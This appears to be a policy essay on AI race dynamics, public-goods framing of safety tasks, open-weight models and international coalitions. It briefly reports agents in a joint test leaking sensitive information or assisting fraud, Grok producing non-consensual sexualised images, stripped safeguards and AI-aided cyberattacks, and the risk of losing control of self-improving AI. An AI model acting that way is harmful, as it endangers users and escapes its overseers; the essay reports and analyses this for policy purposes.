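When losing the race is bad, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 42 points each, though they would get 57 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, and neither does good information, because a developer that knew its rival was careful would still gain by rushing. The payoffs have to change, and a 20-point penalty for rushing would be enough here, since rushing gains a developer 16.6 points against a careful rival and 19.6 against a rusher. If only one side held back, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 20%, which would benefit everyone else but leave that side 19.6 points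 worse off.

**If losing is tolerable**, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither side needs a treaty to choose it. At the original risks, this happens when v is above about 73. A leading state could therefore make its rival more careful by making defeat less frightening, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI and leave other governments alone. But such promises are hard to believe from a state that is about to become far stronger than everyone else.

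**When losing is bad and rushing is very dangerous**, each developer does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is being careful or rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A developer should be careful only if it is almost three-quarters sure that its rival will be too. In this case, verification could be enough to keep both sides careful, without any penalty for rushing.

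The first and last rows differ only in the danger of rushing. A government that thinks it is in the first situation may be in the last, and evidence about the risks could change its choice even if it felt the same about its rival. That is a strong practical reason to share such evidence with a rival.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern when the players can change course at any time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If the risk is low, they race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last. If it is high, only pacing is stable. Hidden progress makes pacing harder,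 because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier. In its model, even the risk of an enormous catastrophe does not deter players from racing to be first. The disaster would hit both players whoever caused it, so it does not affect either player's choice between moving first and moving second. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a developer that slows down makes a disaster less likely. If it does, fear of disaster can restrain the developer. A developer that expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway has little reason to wait.

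### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours. They arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It can trap even states that don't want to exploit each other, because each has to prepare in case the other does.

AI easily produces such fears. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A new data centre may serve hospitals, weapons designers or both. If Washington builds more of them as insurance against a Chinese breakthrough, planners in Beijing may see a bid for superintelligence and order their own, which then seems to prove Washington right. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms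 Race* similarly describes how a step one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

The atomic bomb is the best-known weapon built out of fear of a rival's project. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Better information about a rival may therefore come too late to stop a programme that has gained its own momentum.

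Reassurance can help if a state backs it with something its rivals can see. Speeches alone don't do this, and disclosing too much may expose secrets or targets.

### The case for racing

Some people accept all of this and still think that their country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument before they attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The case rests on four assumptions:

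- Developers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Someone else is racing or probably will.

If a rival would use its victory to impose a permanent dictatorship on the world, that victory is itself a catastrophe, and v falls to 0 in the payoff example. Rushing is then the best choice even at the higher risks. If the rival is careful, a side gets 54 by rushing and 47.5 by being careful. If the rival rushes, it gets 18 by rushing and 6 by being careful. Someone who expects a rival to impose such a dictatorship can therefore take the danger of AI very seriously and still want to hurry.

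Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it would harm people too. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so slower development would slow safety research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of racing, argues that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous stage arrives, whereas a country with a close rival can't. According to Amadori and colleagues, he also expects that once an American victory is certain, Washington could offer China a deal that includes safety rules and a promise of non-interference. The race models give some support to his claim about the benefit of a lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose strength is public knowledge takes more care the further ahead it is.

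### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the four assumptions at first and argue that racing is still a bad idea. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers did not intend, is only one of the dangers. A small group could misuse AI that obeys it perfectly, a frightened rival could start a war, and societies could break down under rapid change or gradually hand power to machines. Technical safety research doesn't solve these other problems, which require laws, negotiations and new institutions. Those take time that a race would use up.

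Racing also weakens technical safety research. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Safety researchers may still need advanced models, but getting them sooner has this drawback.

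Winning the race may not let the winner dominate its rivals. The winner may need to be far ahead, since a rival only slightly behind could still defend itself. Spies may steal the leading model, and a rival may sabotage the project or attack its data centres. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the winner may lose control of it and gain no power over its rivals.

The paper sums up the argument in a series of payoff tables. At the start, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers of a race lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. Doubts about the prize lower racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of deterrence and cooperation raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt. The exact numbers mean little, as the paper says, but their order matters. A supporter of racing would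 probably object most to the last change, because it assumes that cooperation can work.

Even in the final table, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but they note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would make racing harder to defend. They mainly reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They also think cooperation, and perhaps the threat of sabotage, can change the rival's choice.

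Whether China is racing is therefore a central question. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign, at least in public, that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who traced the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. This is a reason not to panic, but a secret programme would leave few public signs, and China's intentions could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues also argue that Washington has not raced consistently, citing its earlier loosening of some chip controls. That evidence is much weaker now, because Washington tightened controls again in November 2026.

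The "triple risk" in the paper's title is losing the race, setting off a war and losing control of AI. The paper's claims about war are cautious, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over a computer program. But a sudden, obvious advance by one side could change that, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

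They object that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then accept American terms. The American government would have to use its lead to work on safety, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. The race models suggest that a country with a lead can take more care without falling behind, but they can't show that its government would do so.

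### Competition between companies of one country

All this may give foreign rivals too much of the blame. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and they would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of race, with three companies in one country and no foreign competitor.

The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies share the danger of a catastrophe, but only one can win the commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Each company therefore takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but gets the full benefit of its improved chance of winning.

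| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed no longer helps to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model reproduced that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The contest's share of the added risk also depends on how it is calculated. Averaged over two methods, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, or 44% if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25%. The model shows that commerce could be enough to produce a very fast race, but since it has no foreign rivals, it can't show whether commerce matters more than geopolitics.

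In this model, better safety research lowers the danger, but companies respond by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it would fall only to 66%.

If competition between companies at home causes much of the harm, a government can act on it without other countries' cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is easier to solve among those companies than between the United States and China, because a government can bind all of its companies by the same rule and punish those that break it, while no authority can do that to the two states.

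The two kinds of rivalry support each other. Companies cite China when they oppose rules at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which argued that copyright restrictions would hurt America's chances in the race. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying behind the race story comes from the technology industry. The companies have a commercial interest in the argument, though they may also believe it, and several of their leaders have spoken in favour of pacing.

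One way to tell whether American AI companies are racing China or each other is to watch what they do when China falls further behind. If fear of China drives them, a longer American lead should make them more willing to slow down. If they keep hurrying because another American company is close behind, an agreement with Beijing would not be enough to make them careful.

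## Which safety tasks need everyone and which do not

Rivalry between states hinders some safety tasks more than others. A researcher who finds a better way to test models can give it to every developer, including those in rival states, without waiting for a treaty. A developer that refuses to build a dangerous model achieves much less if a competitor builds one the next month. Before choosing a course, an actor needs to know how much its task depends on others' cooperation.

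### Three ways in which efforts add up

Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it, and if one person's enjoyment doesn't reduce what is left for others. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits this description. Traditional theory assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what a group's members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that in some cases the smallest contribution decides the outcome, and in others the largest does.

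Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The group gets 16 units if the outcome depends on the sum, 2 if it depends on the weakest effort and 9 if it depends on the best effort. If the country contributing 9 units raises its contribution to 12, the sum rises to 19 and the best effort to 12, but the weakest effort is still 2.

The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, discusses real cases of all three:

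- **Best effort:** One country with a suitable spacecraft could deflect an asteroid and save everyone.
- **Sum:** Climate change depends on the world's total emissions, so a tonne saved in Brazil helps as much as a tonne saved in Belgium.
- **Weakest effort:** The world is rid of polio only when the last country is, because the virus can spread again from there.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-effort tasks less than the other two kinds, even though weakest-effort tasks look the hardest. Nobody can make up for a member who shirks, so each member knows its own contribution counts. When the best effort decides, everyone can hope that someone else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and also found the least free riding when the weakest effort decided and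 the most when the best effort did.

The eradication of smallpox shows how states can complete a task that needs all of them. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett estimates that eradicating the disease cost about $100 million more than controlling it, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, since it could then stop vaccinating too. But some poor countries could not afford their part, and the campaign nearly failed.

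Restraint in AI lacks this incentive. No country made money from smallpox, whereas the last developer still willing to build a very powerful and dangerous model would have the market to itself. It would suffer in a disaster like everyone else, but a developer in a race may accept that risk. Cooperation is harder still because AI developers don't know where the threshold for catastrophe is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players had to contribute enough to stay clear of a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes.

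### Sorting the main tasks

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three categories to AI. It classes technical breakthroughs as best-effort goods, common standards for assessing safety as combined-effort goods, and basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-effort good. The table sorts more specific tasks the same way.

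| Task | What decides the result | What one actor can do alone | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend | Mostly the best effort | Find a method and share it | Others do not use it |
| Methods for evaluating models | Mostly the best effort | Build good tests and give them away | Developers skip the tests or ignore the results |
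| Warnings about flaws and incidents | The sum | Report what it finds | Large gaps where nobody reports |
| Defences against misuse | Mostly the sum, or each country's own effort | Repair software, stockpile vaccines, watch for outbreaks | Poorly defended neighbours |
| Protecting a dangerous model from theft | The weakest effort among those who hold it | Guard its own copy | One successful theft |
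| Not building a catastrophically dangerous model | The weakest effort among those able to build it | Remove its own share of the danger | One holdout |
| Not releasing such a model | The weakest effort among those who have it | Withhold its own | One release |

In the last three rows, "everyone" is a smaller group than it was for smallpox, which every country had to eliminate. Few companies can build a frontier model, so a limit on building them needs far fewer parties than the UN has members, though it will need more as training becomes cheaper.

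The tasks in the first two rows offer the most to an actor without partners and require little from rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete. Blomquist and colleagues warn that it wastes time to negotiate an international agreement on something a single organisation could do, or to press individual firms to do what only an agreement can achieve.

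### The doubtful cases

Some tasks are best-effort at the discovery stage but become weakest-effort at the adoption stage. A single good laboratory may discover a technique that makes AI much safer, but each developer decides for itself whether to use it. If the technique delays a product by three months, a hurried developer may leave it out, and the world is still exposed to that developer's mistakes.

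Preventing drug resistance also requires every country's help, because a resistant strain that develops in one careless country can spread to all the careful ones. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett noted that existing methods could prevent resistance, but that governments were doing very little with them.

Even a developer with good safeguards may not keep using them. Mengesha reports that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without those safeguards. This may be reasonable for a company that sees no point in being the only careful one, but it means one careless developer can make others less careful.

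The burden a safety technique places on developers therefore matters almost as much as its quality. A method that makes models more reliable and adds only a day's work will probably spread without any agreement, while one that halves a model's speed will mostly reach developers who were already careful. A funder who expects no treaty has good reason to support researchers who reduce the burden of known techniques, even if a new discovery would bring more prestige.

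Some inexpensive and useful safety techniques have the drawback of also making AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues list work that developers can separate fairly cleanly from capabilities, such as incident procedures, testing protocols, tools for detecting harmful output and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work much harder to separate, including improvements in reliability and scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check themselves. The decision to publish is easy for the first kind of work. For the second, a developer might prefer to share details only with selected recipients or through a trusted intermediary, although this would slow adoption.

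Likewise, only some defences against misuse need every country to take part. Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-effort good, since a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. That applies to preventing the attack, but a country can still limit the damage at home with vaccines, protective equipment and early detection. For this reason, Barrett expects governments to spend more on these measures than on prevention. A government that can't stop foreign attackers from getting dangerous AI may also find that limiting the damage at home is a better use of its money.

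A case from December 2025 shows that national action can give only partial protection against harm from abroad. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot while Britain, France and others investigated. The company then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal. National laws changed what users in those countries could do, but they could not stop a user elsewhere from making images of a Malaysian or British victim. Regulators had one advantage in this case, because Grok ran on xAI's own computers and the company could still switch the function off.

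### What a partial coalition achieves

To estimate how much a group can gain in a weakest-effort task when some developers stay outside, suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a global disaster over some period. The chance that all ten avoid disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the overall risk is about 40%.

Suppose seven of them form a coalition and become perfectly safe. Only the other three can still fail, so the risk falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This removes almost two-thirds of the danger, so a coalition can help with a weakest-effort task even if not everyone joins.

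The result depends heavily on who stays outside. If the three outsiders are the frontier developers, with more powerful models and a 20% risk each, the chance of disaster starts at 64%, and the same seven developers can lower it only to 49%.

| What changes | Ten developers at 5% each | Seven at 5%, three frontier developers at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 64% |
| The seven become perfectly safe | 14% | 49% |
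| The other three become perfectly safe | 30% | 30% |
| The other three halve their risk | 35% | 49% |

In the right-hand column, halving the risk from the three frontier developers does as much good as making the other seven perfectly safe. A coalition that can't recruit those three might therefore achieve more by giving them a cheap safety technique than by adding rules for its own members. It should also measure its success by the share of the danger it covers, not by its number of members, because here seven members out of ten remove less than a quarter of the risk.

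All of these figures assume that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. But developers use similar training methods and hire from one another. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) also say, in a joint report on Chinese AI, that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. A flaw in one company's approach could therefore turn up in several models.

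In the extreme case where all ten developers share one hidden flaw, either all of them fail or none does, and the overall risk is 5% instead of 40%. It stays at 5% when seven of them become safe, because the other three still have the flaw. At the opposite extreme, no two developers ever fail together, so the risks add up to 50% and the coalition lowers them to 15%. Shared flaws make the starting risk smaller and a partial coalition less useful. They also make research more valuable, since one discovery could fix every developer's problem if all of them adopt it.

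Developers also react to one another. If the seven slow down, the other three may see a chance to win and take more risks. If their risk rises from 5% to 15% each, the total would be 39%, and the coalition would have achieved almost nothing. If the seven instead share techniques that cut the outsiders' risk to 2.5% each, the total falls to 7%. A coalition should therefore watch outsiders' behaviour as closely as its members'.

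### Open-weight models

The release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and change, is the clearest weakest-effort case in AI. If one turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, a single developer's decision to release it would expose every country, however careful the others had been.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, add a safeguard or shut the model down. It loses these powers over the copies once it publishes the weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes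 only a few. An inspector who could find the training site would have little hope of finding every copy.

Deleting a model isn't a reliable remedy, even if nobody has released it. Training spreads copies over many chips and saves more along the way, and Barnett notes that no one has yet found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that all of them are gone. This is a reason to stop before training as well as before release. But Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that someone could later modify to be harmful or use to speed up AI research, so a government that applied it strictly would forbid a great deal.

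Chinese open-weight models show how thoroughly a release can spread. According to the House committees, American companies from start-ups to members of the Fortune 500 already use them widely. Much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that does not disclose its origin. The committees studied Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to their report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts.

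Airbnb runs these models on American infrastructure and, like DoorDash, has not paid a Chinese developer, so neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw them by cancelling a contract. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and helping a guest change a booking is harmless. But if companies and officials have trouble tracing models in ordinary commercial use, they would be far less likely to find models that people were hiding.

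The committees' evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete programs for exploiting software flaws. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders some months to prepare, but it could not stop the capability from spreading.

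South Korea may already have seen the consequences. Attackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, and the committees cite public reports that they used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, a model released by a Chinese developer helped harm South Korea, whose regulators had no way to recall it. The attacks were far less serious than an existential catastrophe, and criminals also misuse closed models.

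Openness also has large benefits. Even its critics in Congress accept this. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two chairmen recognised that open models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patients' records there. Researchers outside the large companies can study the weights directly and may find dangers that the developer missed. Open models also make it harder for a few companies or governments to control access to AI, which matters to anyone who fears concentrated power as much as misuse.

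American policy is also moving towards more openness. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees also recommend an American open-weight initiative. These measures could reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once it was released, whichever country it came from.

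For models that pose no catastrophic danger, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks. The balance changes as models approach the ability to help with a biological weapon or to act beyond human control, because a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back. Supporters of release can reasonably argue that one more model adds little harm when an equally dangerous one is already public. A developer that would be the first to release such a model can't use this argument, because it would be the weakest link.

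The House committees mention that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, which they present as a danger to American companies that depend on those models. But if China withheld the weights of its most dangerous future models, other countries would gain some of the protection they might otherwise seek in a treaty, whatever Beijing's motive. People would still have the models they had already downloaded.

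## Building a coalition of willing states

If a coalition of willing states only restrains its own developers, it removes only the danger those developers pose, which for middle powers is a small share of the total. A coalition without the United States and China therefore has to do more. It can produce things outsiders also want, such as good tests and early warnings, or it can use what its members control, such as chip-making machines and large markets, to change what outsiders do.

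### Choosing members and a first promise

A coalition's founders can seek many members or seek members with leverage, meaning control over something a frontier developer can't easily replace. A large membership suits a coalition that wants to set standards, because a common test becomes more useful with every country that accepts its results. A coalition that wanted to influence Washington and Beijing would gain more from the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, because of their chip industries, than from fifty countries without such industries.

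The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence could work without worldwide adoption. Its members would need to control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The argument is most convincing for a coalition that includes the United States, because a coalition without American chip designers and cloud companies would control only part of the supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such a coalition, which Washington and Beijing would lead.

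Recruiting for numbers has a known weakness, because states sign most readily when the commitments fall on someone else. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Seven weeks later, when France offered a text with commitments for the signatories themselves, only five of the 20 countries were among the first to sign.

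A coalition's first commitment should be useful even if no other state joins. Two countries that promise to exchange warnings within a day are both safer at once, whereas a ban on very large training runs that neither of them hosts achieves nothing until others adopt it. Starting with a modest commitment also lets members find out whether their partners keep promises before much depends on it.

However, commitments of this sort rarely restrain anyone, and a coalition can exchange test methods for years without adopting stronger commitments. Founders can reduce that risk by including the next step and the condition that triggers it in the first agreement. For example, members might agree that a limit on training will apply to all of them once they jointly control a stated share of the world's chip-making equipment.

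### Why a penalty can hold a club together

*Climate Clubs*, a 2015 paper by the American economist William Nordhaus, addresses free riding in climate policy, where voluntary agreements either demand little or lose members. It proposes a club whose members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a small, uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. In Nordhaus's model, the tariff made a large and ambitious coalition stable, whereas no coalition that cut emissions by much was stable without it.

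Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten countries can each make an effort that costs the country 10 and gives every one of the ten a benefit of 3. If all of them make it, each gains 30 − 10 = 20. But a country that joins gets back only 3 of the 10 it spends, so it always does better by 7 if it stays out. Now suppose every member imposes a penalty of 2 on every outsider.

| Other countries already in the club | Gain from joining, no penalty | Gain from joining, with the penalty |
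|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | −1 |
| 4 | −7 | +1 |
| 9 | −7 | +11 |

With the penalty, five countries are enough to sustain the club, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. With fewer than five, the club collapses, so a club that starts penalising outsiders too early may never grow. Penalties usually hurt the members too. If each member loses 0.5 for every outsider it penalises, the smallest lasting club has six members instead of five.

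Nordhaus put the tariff on all goods, not just carbon-intensive ones, because its purpose was to make membership worth having. An AI club could also use a penalty unrelated to AI, but most proposals rely on things AI developers need.

| Possible penalty | Who could apply it | Main cost or risk to members |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips, memory or chip-making machines | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Lost sales, retaliation, and new competitors |
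| Closing the market to AI services that fail common tests | The European Union and other large markets | Losing access to the best models |
| Reserving government contracts for firms that comply | Any member | Higher prices and less choice |
| Refusing to recognise outsiders' safety certificates | Countries with their own testing bodies | Small, but so is the pressure |
| Withholding safety warnings | Any member | More danger for everyone, including members |

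A coalition should exclude outsiders from commercial benefits but keep sharing its safety research with them. A climate club can impose tariffs on outsiders without making warming worse, but an AI coalition that withholds safety research may leave an outsider unaware of a dangerous flaw, which could cause a disaster that also harms the coalition's members.

Supply restrictions also become less effective once they are used. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea responded to Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals by building up its own producers. A coalition may therefore gain more by credibly threatening restrictions than by imposing them.

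AI also differs from climate policy in which states would be outside the club. Nordhaus's club could begin with large economies, but a middle-power club would have to put pressure on the two largest, which can retaliate. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. A government whose hospitals or ministries run on American AI might hesitate to close its market or withhold chip-making machines.

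### Defection and the open door

A member can defect by leaving, or it can stay and quietly stop complying. The founders should decide beforehand what happens in each case. Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the other members time to adjust. Benefits that end automatically when a member breaks a rule are better than penalties that need a vote, since few governments will volunteer to punish an ally.

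The costs of membership will also fall unevenly. If a coalition withheld chip-making machines, ASML and the Netherlands would bear most of the lost sales, while Finland might lose nothing. Without a fund to compensate the countries that lose the most, the countries with the most leverage would have the strongest reasons to leave.

The United States and China also need a way to join, because the coalition can't control the main danger until they do or accept equivalent limits. It helps to publish the terms of entry at the start and apply them to everyone. It also helps to tie penalties to what a state does, so that a country that hasn't signed but keeps to the limits faces none. Companies and technical agencies can take part before their governments do. Founders will be tempted to weaken the text to attract a great power, but this can lead to an agreement like the New Delhi declaration, which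 both governments endorsed and which required nothing of either.

### The network of safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, is the longest-running of the current coalitions. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members confirmed the new name, which drops the word "safety", at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator. The narrower focus may have made it easier for the United States to stay, although the change looks like a retreat.

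The network does not bind its members, and its main products are three joint tests and a guide. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second test, which checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the third and largest, which tested agents. In one part, Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents behaved safely only 60 to 70% of the time, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversations. The members also tried using two other AI models as judges. These disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages.

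In the other part of the exercise, which covered cyberattacks, the two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The exercise was meant to improve testing, and these findings help with that, but they are less useful as warnings because the samples were small and UK AISI did not name the models. The United States is a member of the network but is not listed as a participant.

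The guide appeared in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test, bring out everything a model can do and keep results comparable. Alongside it, the French institute advised evaluators with little money to settle first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The network doesn't meet that standard yet, because no member has to act when a model does badly.

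Even so, the network's commitments are useful regardless of who else joins, and it has survived a change in the US government's attitude. It works as a place to develop common tests. A coalition that wanted to stop a dangerous release would also need the power to do so, which belongs to governments rather than their testing institutes.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. It dates back to a May 2024 agreement on the science of AI safety. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will collaborate on security standards that each can recognise, share more information, and hold regular exchanges between their institutes on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing.

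The announcement includes no budget, deadline or penalty, and the renewed partnership has so far produced no other public result. The two countries can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. An existing secure channel is more useful than a promise to design one, but relying on it would make the most sensitive exchanges depend partly on an alliance whose largest member is the United States.

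Neither country has a leading independent AI developer, but Google DeepMind is registered in Britain, which gives the British government some legal power over one frontier laboratory despite its American owner. The partnership does not mention using this power. In 2027 Britain also takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and its prime minister has promised to put AI at the centre of the agenda. If the two countries had tested methods by then, they would have something specific to propose.

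### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The six governments on the first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed. By the next day, the list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

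The signatories made three main commitments.

- **Evaluation:** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and to create a public repository.
- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law must settle who is liable for large-scale damage, even across borders.
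- **Warnings:** Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. On incident reports, the signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The promise to be able to shut down a model during training goes beyond most public commitments, because many dangers could appear before release. Several other promises are qualified. Developers agree to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by the competent national authorities, but this requires little of an American company as long as Washington sets no binding standards. The text contains no deadlines, budget, staff or shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*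 (Nichols, 2026) adds that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

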